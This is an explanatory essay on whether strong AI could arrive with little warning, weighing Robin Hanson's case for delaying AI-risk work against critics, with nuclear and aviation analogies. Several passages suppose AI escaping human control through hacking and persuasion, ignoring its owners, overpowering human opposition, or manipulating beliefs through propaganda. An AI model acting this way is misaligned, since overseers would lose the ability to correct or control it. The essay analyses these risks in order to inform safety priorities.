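# Could strong AI arrive with little warning, and how should that affect priorities among extinction risks?

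## What it would mean for strong AI to arrive unexpectedly

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Many researchers who study threats to human survival count it among those threats, because people might lose control of such systems or use them to do enormous harm. They disagree about how much attention it deserves. Some say it is too distant to deserve as much as pandemics or nuclear war, because nuclear warheads already exist and the next pandemic could start this winter. Others answer that strong AI could come before anyone is ready for it. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, for example, states that nobody can be confident that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, is more than a decade away.

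Two people may disagree about when strong AI will arrive. They may also agree on the date but disagree about what happens afterwards or how much notice the world will get.

### Risks, timelines and time to prepare

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term existential risk, which covers human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) recommends the plainer term "extinction risk" wherever it is adequate, but describes a case that this term handles badly. A totalitarian regime takes over the world, uses mass surveillance to prevent rebellion, and lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. The eruption causes the extinction, but the regime does most of the damage. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) adds a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence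 level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation. Permanent AI rule over a living human population could likewise be an existential catastrophe without extinction.

Greaves also shows that "extinction" needs careful definition when discussing AI. If intelligent, sentient machines replaced humans, an impartial observer need not call the change a catastrophe. But "extinction risk" usually means the risk that humans die out, whatever comes after them, and it is in this sense that AI is grouped with pandemics and nuclear war.

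A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. A hypothetical forecaster might give strong AI a 10% chance of arriving within three years, a 50% chance within twelve, and a 20% chance of arriving more than forty years from now. The horizon is the period over which we judge whether it arrives. In this example, strong AI is unlikely over a three-year horizon and as likely as not over a twelve-year one. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that a single year is a poor summary of such a distribution, because most listeners will think the forecast was wrong if that year comes and strong AI hasn't arrived.

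Strong AI arrives unexpectedly, in the sense that matters most for safety, if warning time is shorter than preparation time. Warning time runs from the appearance of evidence that would persuade decision-makers to act to the arrival of the dangerous system. It does not begin when a researcher becomes privately convinced, because that persuades nobody with the power to act. Preparation time is how long people need to prepare safeguards once serious work begins. These safeguards may include testing methods, protection against theft, laws and agreements between states.

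### Date, speed and warning

Suppose a company builds strong AI in January 2031, a system able to overpower human opposition follows some time later, and safeguards take four years to prepare. The dates in this example are invented.

| | Strong AI | Dangerous system | Evidence that moves officials | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow change, early notice | January 2031 | January 2037 | January 2030 | 7 years |
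| Slow change, late notice | January 2031 | January 2037 | January 2036 | 1 year |
| Fast change, early notice | January 2031 | July 2031 | January 2026 | 5½ years |
| Fast change, late notice | January 2031 | July 2031 | January 2031 | 6 months |

Strong AI arrives at the same time in every row of the table, but it takes either six years or six months to go from useful to dangerous. At either speed, the world may or may not have its four years, depending on how far in advance we know. That depends on secrecy and politics as well as technology.

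Researchers usually call the speed of change "takeoff speed". Bostrom defined it in 2014 as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra finds both ends of that interval hard to define and prefers to measure effects in the physical world. Cotra imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists who develop batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields will then make in each calendar year.

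On a "fast takeoff" view, software improves itself for some months while physical technology changes little, and then centuries of invention follow within months or even days. On a "slow" view, AI cannot improve itself that quickly until machines also automate the physical work behind it, such as making chips. The world still becomes unrecognisable within a few years, but people see factories and laboratories changing beforehand. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff, with automated science speeding up research modestly or only keeping it at its present rate. People with any of these views could forecast the same year for the arrival of strong AI.

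On the fast view, if the decisive improvement happens in software, someone watching the economy or the physical world for signs of danger may see very little until late.

### Four ways to be surprised

The simplest way strong AI could arrive unexpectedly is through a sudden jump in ability. Such a jump is called a discontinuity, and it delivers in one step what would have taken many years at the earlier rate of progress. For example, a new training method might work far better than its inventors hoped, so that the next model can do things nobody expected for another decade. This would surprise developers as well as the public, governments and forecasters, because developers find out what a model can do by testing it. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a breakthrough could take ten years or come tomorrow. It also notes that superforecasters,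 people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved this in July 2025. The result is good evidence of a surprise but weaker evidence of a jump, because steady progress also surprises people who have underestimated its rate.

In a feedback loop, AI speeds up AI research, and no single step has to be large. If each round of improvement doubles the pace of work, progress that once took twelve months takes six, then three, then six weeks, and more than three and a half years of progress at the starting rate fits into less than two. Such growth can be smooth and still very fast. If it goes far enough, it becomes an intelligence explosion. The sudden, local version, in which one project leaves all others behind, is often called "foom". Developers can watch the loop from inside,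 though they may misjudge where it leads. It surprises anyone who projects the old rate forward, and it can surprise even forecasters who expect the rate to rise.

In November 2026, the speed of AI progress surprised even forecasters known for expecting it to be rapid. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had studied the company Anthropic and estimated that the benchmark scores of its internal models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI's contribution alone would make progress roughly 1.7 times as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project admitted that even the most aggressive of their group's model-based forecasts had given a speed-up this large from AI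 less than a 4% chance. That forecast was less than three months old. When it was made, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that better methods and evidence left them "somewhat more confident".

The measurement is imprecise. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR's 95% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and that different assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions give results from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, there is hardly any speed-up to explain. But if the central estimate is about right, specialists who were looking for this effect still underestimated it.

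Progress can also stay hidden inside a company, known to its developers but not to the public, governments or outside forecasters. METR needed eleven weeks, with access to internal data and interviews with staff, to produce its figure, which it published about thirteen months after the faster growth began. Readers still cannot check all of the reasoning. METR judged that changes in the growth of computing power for training do not explain the speed-up, but 凤凰网 notes that the public version of the report omits the specific evidence for this.

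It is debatable how much of that surprise came from secrecy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had already been talking about their internal pace of development, and thinks many people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier. On this account, people were surprised because they failed to act on public evidence. The management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins call such cases "predictable surprises". According to MDWiki's *Predictable surprise*, they define these as problems that at least some people know are getting worse and will probably become crises, but which decision-makers either do not prioritize or respond to too slowly to prevent severe damage. Fixing the problem tends to demand a lot now and bring benefits only later. Specialists may foresee the event while governments and the public remain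 unprepared, even though they had access to the facts.

These routes can combine. A feedback loop may begin in models that a company has not released, and officials may then ignore the first reports of it. The distinction still matters because a rule forcing companies to disclose their results would help against secrecy but not against a jump that the developers themselves failed to foresee.

### Which milestone?

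A predicted date for strong AI means little without a definition of strong AI. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for strong AI, was either 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition.

The AI Futures Project defines some of its milestones by the choices a company would make. With an Automated Coder, a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. With a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A SAR could take over improving AI and still be a mediocre lawyer or diplomat. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), by contrast, is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The threshold for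 strong AI is somewhat lower than for TED-AI, since such an AI has to match people at nearly everything but need not beat the best of them.

Loss of human control is a different sort of event because it concerns who can still decide what happens. Mowshowitz distinguishes three events: the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice; visible takeover, when AIs are clearly in charge; and the death of every human. The point of no return may pass unnoticed and may have no exact date. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. By that definition, the catastrophe would normally occur when humans lost control, even if extinction came decades later or never. The exception would be if the AIs in charge happened to preserve most of what people value.

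The usual order is therefore SAR, TED-AI, loss of control, extinction. Mowshowitz expects the step from SAR to TED-AI to be quick, since a company could set its automated researchers to building better AI. But none of these events guarantees the next, so a forecast that SAR will arrive by a certain year does not imply extinction by that year. Automated researchers might run short of computing power, safeguards might keep a TED-AI under human control, and people might survive under AI rule. The order could also differ, since an AI with exceptional skill at hacking and persuasion might escape control while human experts still surpassed it in many other fields.

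It is also hard to say exactly when a milestone has been reached. Ord's Forethought essay compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can see the cloud from below and sensibly prepare for it, but they cannot say exactly when they entered it. A February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that existing systems already counted as AGI. Ord would set the bar higher but concedes that the point is debatable. For planning, he prefers to ask when AI will change civilisation, for instance by becoming able to take over from humanity if its goals conflicted with ours.

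### How "soon" came to mean a few years

The mathematician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. He reasoned that a machine that surpassed every person at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. The dispute over sudden arrival took much of its present form in 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and Robin Hanson, an economist, debated it in a long series of blog essays, including "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff". Yudkowsky thought that a single project might improve its AI so quickly that it outran the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to spread across many projects, and has also argued that most work on the danger can wait until strong AI is closer.

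In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) used "soon" for AI that arrived within two decades and "later" for the five or so decades after that, and reported that almost everyone thought "later" much more likely. This timescale supported optimism about preparation, because a fifteen-year programme of work could still be finished before AI arrived, even if it arrived "soon".

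In April 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner wrote on the site *Rising Tide* that even "long" timelines had become "crazy short". According to Forethought, people with short timelines used to expect AGI in ten to twenty years, while their opponents saw no sign of it in the next thirty. Many of those opponents now say ten or twenty. Within a five-year period, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about fifty years away to about five. In November 2026 Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year.

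People still use the old labels despite this shift, which makes the labels misleading. Someone who calls strong AI "distant" today may mean fifteen years away, which would have counted as "soon" in 2015.

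## The case for waiting, and what it depends on

Robin Hanson, who argued against Yudkowsky in 2008, has made the fullest case for leaving most work on AI risk until later. He does not regard the risk as imaginary. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that AI would be a big part of the world when it came and would then deserve a fair amount of effort. He objected to making that effort before anyone knew much about what AI would look like. His argument, gathered from the interview and from posts on his blog, has four premises:

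1. Strong AI is far off, probably by a century or more.
2. We will see concrete problems before they become dangerous to the world.
3. Safety work is inefficient until there are real designs to study.
4. Money and talent have better uses today, and money saved now will pay for more work later.

Someone who accepts all four can still want a few people to keep watch, as Hanson does. The dispute is over whether AI should receive a large share of the effort to protect humanity's future.

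### Why Hanson expected plenty of time

Hanson told his interviewers that human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several. AI researchers tended to say forty or fifty years, but he thought their answers were inconsistent. In one survey, they put the date when most people would lose their jobs to machines about twice as far away as the date when computers could do nearly everything. He also saw the excitement of 2019 as one more boom like those of the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, when people had pointed to impressive demonstrations too. Bergal (2019), one of the interviewers, thought these long timelines explained much of his disagreement with people who worry about AI.

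Strong AI could arrive early even if the average wait is long, a problem Hanson worked through. Suppose the average wait is two hundred years. If strong AI depends on a single unpredictable breakthrough, it might have the same 1-in-200 chance of arriving in any year, which is 0.5% for next year and about 5% over the next ten. Hanson agreed that someone who believed this had reason to start work now. But if strong AI depends on thousands of small advances, the unexpectedly fast and slow ones mostly cancel out. The total time might then be within 10% of the average, or between 180 and 220 years, so strong AI would not arrive in the next decade.

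Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when it comes in a few big steps, and he thinks the evidence is against this pattern. In every academic field, the most cited papers receive only a small fraction of all citations. The speed of the best locomotive has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, and the biggest jumps make up little of the total increase. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he adds that jumps in narrow technologies average out across a broad field such as energy or transport. "Mental tasks" is an even broader category, so he expects progress there to be smoother.

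But smooth progress means a long wait only if much progress remains to be made. Hanson also accepted this, and said the best guide to how much remains was the judgement of people with long and broad experience in AI. In 2019 he believed they all said strong AI was not close, and he would have been very surprised to meet one who disagreed. Experts now think superintelligence could come as early as 2027, so the source Hanson considered most reliable no longer supports his first premise.

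### Keeping control of firms, armies and AIs

Hanson's second premise relies on a comparison with organisations. Firms, cities and nations are more powerful than individuals and, in his view, smarter. They sometimes do great harm, but people keep them under control in most important ways, and "none have so far destroyed the world", he wrote in an August 2017 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Outsiders can sue a firm, buy from a competitor, shame it or vote for a government that will regulate it, so they rarely need to inspect its internal management. Its owners also have reason to keep control, because they lose most if it goes wrong.

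Hanson expects the same methods to work on AI. If an AI that schedules taxis stops sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm will notice quickly and replace it. An AI that runs the whole firm, or an army, could do more damage by ignoring its owners. But human managers and generals already stage coups, and he sees no reason to worry more about losing an army to an AI than to a group of officers. He would require operators to carry liability insurance for accidents that hurt bystanders, such as car or plane crashes.

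The comparison works best when the damage is limited and people survive to deal with it. Insurance can compensate the victims of a plane crash, but not of human extinction. Competition also protects us less if rival firms use copies of the same few models, because a hidden fault could appear everywhere at once. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a 2023 reply, makes the more basic objection that although large organisations may be somewhat superintelligent, success in managing groups of humans is little evidence that we could control a machine far more intelligent than any human or organisation.

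One participant in the discussion of that essay objected that this begs the question. An AI doesn't start out vastly superior to all others, so its superiority can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. Another participant answered that an owner could miss the growth without being outwitted. In 2023, developers had no good measure of what might make a model dangerous, and no automatic cut-off to halt training when a model reached a set level. If so, Hanson's analogy with the taxi firm is too generous, since a missed passenger is much easier to notice than a dangerous ability that nobody has tested for.

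### The exception Hanson allows

In the 2017 post, Hanson agreed that a sudden local takeover, or "foom", could justify wide concern in advance. In his scenario, a small team finds a big improvement to its AI's architecture. The improved system helps the team find several more, while the rest of the world improves much less. Within hours to months, the system is better than everyone else combined at some decisive task, such as stealing resources or innovating. Law, competition and politics can no longer restrain it, so safety depends on the design it started from. Since nobody can say when or where this would happen, the safety work would have to be done beforehand.

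Hanson thinks people underestimate how much they must believe to expect this. Even if machines soon become much smarter than humans, and an economy of smart machines grows much faster than ours, a team that starts out tiny must still outpace the whole world, including other AI teams with similar tools. He gave that outcome a low probability and concluded that work on AI risk had much less social value than its supporters believed.

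He saw only one other motive for society as a whole to worry now, a wish for the present generation to keep control of all future ones. Every generation has slowly lost control of the world to the next, and he thought this problem was both very hard and "not obviously worth solving".

### The cost of starting too early

Hanson argues that early work is inefficient. He asks us to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to solve nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. They could not have built a useful field of study around any of these, because they knew nothing about the weapons, companies or police forces involved. Some of his opponents say that even if AI is distant, we can train researchers and start on problems that future systems will share with present ones. Hanson replies that it makes sense to build a field only shortly before it is needed, so if a field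 takes twenty years to build and won't be needed for two hundred, it is better to wait.

The analogy was more persuasive in 2019 than it is now. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is even roughly right, AI already does a substantial part of the research at leading companies, so researchers have real systems to study. Hanson could answer that strong AI will need a very different design, but he would then have to explain why today's designs will stop improving before they become strong AI. If they don't stop, lessons from today's systems are likely to be useful.

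His argument about resources also depends on how far off strong AI is. If a fund earns 5% a year after inflation, £1 million becomes about £4.3 million in thirty years but only £1.1 million in two. The gain over thirty years might well justify waiting, but the gain over two would hardly matter compared with the loss of two years' work.

Hanson also worries about false alarms. If many people warn the public about AI before the danger is acute, the public may learn to dismiss such warnings as scaremongering and ignore them when they are correct. He also thinks people who study the future spend far too much of their time on AI. He would divide their attention among scenarios roughly by probability, with some extra weight for extreme consequences.

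### What Hanson has said since

In 2023 Hanson restated his position, and *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes much of it. He expected a transition in the next few centuries, most likely caused by AI, after which the world economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. Judging by earlier transitions, he thought this one would last about a decade, which "seems plenty of time" for ordinary testing to reveal problems with AI systems. As his example of people who could not usefully prepare, he now used people in the year 1500 instead of the year 1000. Shapira, who debated him in 2024, put the probability of AI doom at about 50% and reported that Hanson put it below 1%.

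Hanson reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* when it came out in September 2025. By his paraphrase, one of their core arguments is that you can predict little about what a mind will want in new circumstances from knowing how evolution or training shaped it. The review's title, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025), recalls his 2022 complaint that many fears about AI are really fears about change in general. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the review in January 2026, offered to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines.

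Hanson also gives a reason to want human-level AI sooner. He fears that modern cultures are drifting towards values that cannot sustain them, and wrote on Overcoming Bias that he was "a bit more optimistic" about solving this if such AI arrived before our civilisation fell.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan holds a related position, though without Hanson's claim that strong AI is a century away. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which he wrote with Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that we should think of AI as a technology with enormous effects, like electricity or the internet, rather than as a new species. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan still defends this view, but says it holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that any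 laboratory result will suddenly put everyone out of work. He and Hanson both make an exception for sudden change, so both need some way of knowing that it isn't about to happen.

### The argument from present harms

Other critics say that AI is already hurting people and that talk of extinction distracts from this. Most of them do not argue that strong AI is a century away, though they often sound as if they agree with Hanson.

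Some people favor waiting mainly because they think extinction from AI is improbable. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that humanity might not exist in five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered that nobody needed to worry about that scenario. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, Marcus (2026) wrote that AI was already causing harm and that the constant focus on the end of the world had made matters worse. His argument about probability concerns a short horizon. Extinction could be very unlikely by 2030 but much more likely by 2045, and anyone who needs fifteen years to prepare should care about both dates.

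In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Sebastian Benthall (2026) makes the comparison more formally, calculating risk as the probability of a hazard multiplied by the value exposed to it and by how vulnerable that value is. Extinction exposes everything of value, including all the lives people might live until the sun burns out. Benthall objects that more mundane losses are far more likely, and that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard.

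By Benthall's formula, the likelier harm need not be the larger risk, though the complaint about vagueness is fair. Suppose a present harm is certain to kill ten million people and another harm has a 1% chance of killing eight billion. The second has an expected death toll of eighty million, eight times that of the first. The present harm might still deserve more money if we know how to prevent it and have no idea how to prevent the other.

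*If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, from Current Affairs, bases its argument on values and political power. It holds that AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophic harm, whether or not it drives us extinct, and asks why ruthless private companies should have such power over the human future. This objection to corporate power would stand whether strong AI were two years away or two hundred, so no forecast could refute it, but it also gives no reason to wait. Someone who wants to take this power away from AI companies might support many of the same laws as someone who fears extinction.

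### Urgency without a sudden takeover

The writer Wei Dai drafted a reply to Hanson's 2017 post that month and later published it as *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. It gives four reasons to work urgently on alignment (giving AI the values its makers intend) even if no single AI takes over the world.

- Property rights may not survive once AIs are far more capable than people, even if many AIs improve together.
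- Giving an AI the right values, and keeping them stable, is likely to make it much more expensive to build and run. If the first human-level AIs lack such values, safer ones may never catch up with them.
- AIs' share of the economy will grow, perhaps slowly by their standards but quickly by ours. Even if property rights survive, human values may end up governing very little.
- By the time everyone can see that alignment is hard, superintelligence may be close. It could change people's beliefs through propaganda, cults or clever philosophy, and people without an equally capable AI on their side might have no defence.

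The point about property matters for Hanson's own proposal, on Overcoming Bias, for insurance against robots taking most jobs. A fund would split ordinary assets, such as shares and property, into two kinds of claim. One pays out if the share of people in the labour force falls from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years, and the other pays out if it does not. Workers would buy the first and investors the second. This is a sensible way to prepare for sudden mass unemployment without predicting how the robots will work, but it fails if courts can no longer enforce the claims.

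Weak property rights would make the outcome worse, but that alone doesn't show that we must start early. Hanson had similarly objected that an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained why AI might go badly but not why the work couldn't wait. Dai's other points do bear on timing. For example, if safe AIs cannot catch up, the safeguards must be ready when companies deploy the first human-level systems, which could be years before any system can overpower us.

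In the discussion that followed, Hanson said that AGI "isn't remotely close" and that people who receive money to work on a problem usually call for more of it. Dai replied that he had received only some informal prizes for this work and that Christiano was spending his own money on it. Christiano did not think foom highly likely but considered the work urgent. Dai quoted him as giving a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and 35% within twenty. Hanson called these "crazy extreme predictions" and said he would happily bet against them. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that by September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

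Dai also questioned the advice to save. A funder can invest money and spend it later, but researchers who ignore the problem today do not add to the number available in the future. Once the warning signs are clear, money will probably be plentiful and skilled people scarce, so the saved money may buy little. Hanson answered that there must be some resource people can move between now and later, or there would be nothing to discuss. That is true, but it doesn't answer Dai's point about talent.

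### How small a probability deserves attention?

The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, has defended the principle that even a low probability of a large enough harm merits attention. The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives a current example. He long worried more about climate change than about AI, and says he still doesn't know how worried he ought to be about AI, but he has joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of everyone alive.

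An obvious objection is that this standard is so low that every imagined catastrophe meets it. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people still amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and an inventive person could think of a hundred such catastrophes. If we also count all future generations, almost no probability is small enough to ignore. Hanson complained in 2023 that people who worry about AI often reason like this, using "a Pascal's wager sort of calculus" in which any tiny risk could justify large cuts in AI progress.

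I think the objection defeats one use of the principle, arguing from the size of the harm alone, but not the principle itself.

A probability estimate needs a basis, such as a known mechanism, a track record or the judgement of informed people, and for most invented catastrophes nobody can supply one. Investigating a strange danger also takes fewer resources than making it a priority, since a few people can study it for a year and drop it if they find nothing. Spending a large sum of money on it needs the further justification that the spending would lower the risk.

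AI passes the first of these tests more easily than an invented catastrophe does. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* cites a survey in which over a third of people working in the field gave at least a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, and 5% is not tiny. Even Hanson's figure of under 1% leaves room for a serious risk, since at half a percent the expected loss would be forty million lives. He can accept all this and still recommend waiting, because his main claim is that work done now would achieve little.

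### Comparing warning time with preparation time

Waiting is safe only if warning time is at least as long as preparation time. Suppose a dangerous system will arrive in T years, decision-makers will get W years of warning, and safeguards take P years to prepare. If decision-makers wait for the warning, they start preparing in year T − W and finish in year T − W + P. They finish in time only if P is no greater than W, whatever the value of T.

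| Dangerous system arrives | Warning time | Preparation time | Work starts | Safeguards ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 60 | 15 years | 10 years | Year 45 | Year 55 | 5 years to spare |
| Year 60 | 2 years | 10 years | Year 58 | Year 68 | 8 years late |
| Year 20 | 15 years | 10 years | Year 5 | Year 15 | 5 years to spare |
| Year 20 | 2 years | 10 years | Year 18 | Year 28 | 8 years late |

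Suppose safeguards take ten years to develop. With fifteen years of warning, people can wait to start, whether the system is twenty years away or sixty. With only two years of warning, they will finish eight years late in either case. Knowing that the system was sixty years away would help, because people could then start in year 50. Because nobody knows the date, Hanson needs his second premise as well as his first. But if the system is only six years away, there is no time to wait, since even people who start today will finish four years late.

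Hanson's own figures imply less time to prepare than he suggests. If the transition to an AI economy lasts about a decade, and officials are convinced halfway through it, they have about five years left. That may be plenty of time to notice a problem, as he says, but officials would only begin preparing once they had noticed it. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. He argued in a 2017 essay that there will never be an agreed signal that it is time to prepare.

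Hanson's best reply is that a rich and frightened world could prepare faster. He told Dai that solving problems depends mostly on total resources rather than time. If the work would take a hundred researchers ten years, five hundred could do it in two. Two years of warning would then be enough, provided the other four hundred researchers existed and knew what to do.

Several people in the same discussion doubted that research works this way. One said that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein, and that fifty Einsteins would not have found general relativity fifty times as fast. Another guessed that the output of a software project grows with time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that rule, replacing a hundred researchers with ten thousand would shorten a ten-year project only to five years. Shortening it to two would take ten billion researchers,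 more than the world's population. This guess is too pessimistic for problems that separate teams can attack independently, because each new team adds another chance of a breakthrough. But some safeguards, such as treaties and the training of experts, clearly take time however much money is spent on them.

Dai thinks the safest approaches to alignment may require solving philosophical problems, which could take a century. Even "a clear 10-year warning" would then come far too late. Hanson doubts that such philosophy will be of much use and expects more from work on real systems. If he is right, preparation may be quick enough that waiting is safe, but only if systems useful for this work appear well before dangerous ones. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model divides effort between early and late arrival when nobody knows how much warning there will be.

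## Checking the record: how often big advances come without warning

Hanson's case for waiting depends on having years of warning. People who doubt that we will get that much warning often point to nuclear energy and powered flight. Shortly before each was achieved, leading experts thought it was decades away. These cases help us see who was surprised and why, but they can't show how common such surprises are, because people rarely retell the stories of inventions that arrived on schedule.

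### Nuclear energy

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, said in a public talk that anyone who expected to use atomic energy was "talking moonshine". That same month, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* from If Anyone Builds It, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the key idea behind the atomic bomb, while crossing a London street.

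Rutherford's remark was more careful than people tend to think. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote the whole sentence, in which he spoke only of present knowledge and "the means at present at our disposal". His colleagues had recently split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each hit released a lot of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than it produced. Rutherford was right about that method but wrong to believe that no other would do better.

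The discovery of nuclear fission came as a shock, Badash and colleagues write, even after four decades of public discussion of atomic energy. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth a storehouse of explosives that might only need a detonator, and H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel just before the First World War. But nobody knew of a reaction that would work. The physicist Leo Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 but failed to find a suitable element. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That month, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium splits when it absorbs a neutron. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his withdrawal.

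Szilard then tried to persuade Enrico Fermi, who would later build the first reactor, to keep the subject secret. Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!" Asked to explain, he said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. Yudkowsky describes Fermi as 90% confident that a chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. This is fair but leaves out how quickly Fermi started checking. Within weeks he and Szilard had each detected the neutrons that a chain reaction needs, and by the summer they had tested a design together.

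| Event | Date | Time before Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard thinks of the chain reaction | September 1933 | 11 years 11 months |
| Chemists discover fission | December 1938 | 6 years 8 months |
| Experiments show that fission releases neutrons | March 1939 | 6 years 5 months |
| Einstein signs a letter warning President Roosevelt | August 1939 | 6 years |
| Fermi's team achieves a chain reaction | December 1942 | 2 years 8 months |

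The date of the first chain reaction comes from Anderson, a member of the team. Nuclear physicists had more than six years' notice of the bomb. They knew in 1939 that it had come closer, but Badash and colleagues found that the physicists expected the next generation to build it. They misjudged the engineering, which a huge wartime project accelerated. Officials were even slower to respond. Fermi briefed the US Navy in the spring of 1939 without result, and Einstein's letter didn't reach Roosevelt until October. Most other people had no notice, because wartime secrecy hid the project until the headlines about Hiroshima.

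### Powered flight

In a 1908 speech, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. Wilbur made the remark after a disappointing season of glider trials, so it may have reflected discouragement more than a considered forecast. In the winter of 1901, the brothers tested wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel, and the problem soon looked much easier.

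The idea of flight was already familiar, but people were surprised that two bicycle makers, the Wright brothers, solved the engineering so soon. The US War Department had paid the scientist Samuel Langley to build an aeroplane, which fell into the Potomac River nine days before the Wrights succeeded. Few people saw the Wrights' early flights, and the brothers guarded their design. Some respected thinkers were still calling heavier-than-air flight impossible four years after the first flight, and the Wrights did not convince most of the public until they gave demonstrations in 1908.

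The news spread slowly, but this did little harm because the first aeroplanes could do so little. They flew a few hundred feet, and none crossed the Atlantic without stopping until 1919. A shipping company that ignored the Wrights in 1903 still had sixteen years to adapt. Whether strong AI would allow a similar interval depends on how quickly its abilities would grow.

### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

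Yudkowsky used both cases in his 2017 essay, where he argued that no event will make it clear to everyone that strong AI is near. He based the argument partly on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent. Of those who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. They did so within four minutes, according to the online textbook Lumen Learning.

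The experimenters also tested eight groups of three students. Somebody reported the smoke in only three groups, although it grew thick enough to make the students cough. If each student had been as likely to report it as students who were alone, at least one person would have done so in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Only 10% of students reported the smoke when they sat with two actors who ignored it.

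Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened, so each person tries to appear calm while checking how others react, and everyone mistakes the others' calm for evidence of safety. A fire alarm lets people leave without embarrassment, even though most alarms are false, because everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too.

He expects no equivalent for AI, because people can dispute every sign. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, many observers concluded that chess required less general intelligence than they had thought. Researchers also tend to judge the distance to strong AI by how hard their own work feels and whether they know how to build it. Most of them still won't know how to build it when the leading team is about to succeed.

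He also doubted that people who confidently forecast a long wait had thought much about it. At a conference where eminent researchers had agreed that strong AI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One of their examples was scoring 80 or 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, where programs then scored 50 to 60%. Within months a new method reached about 70%, which didn't disprove the prediction but made it look much less safe.

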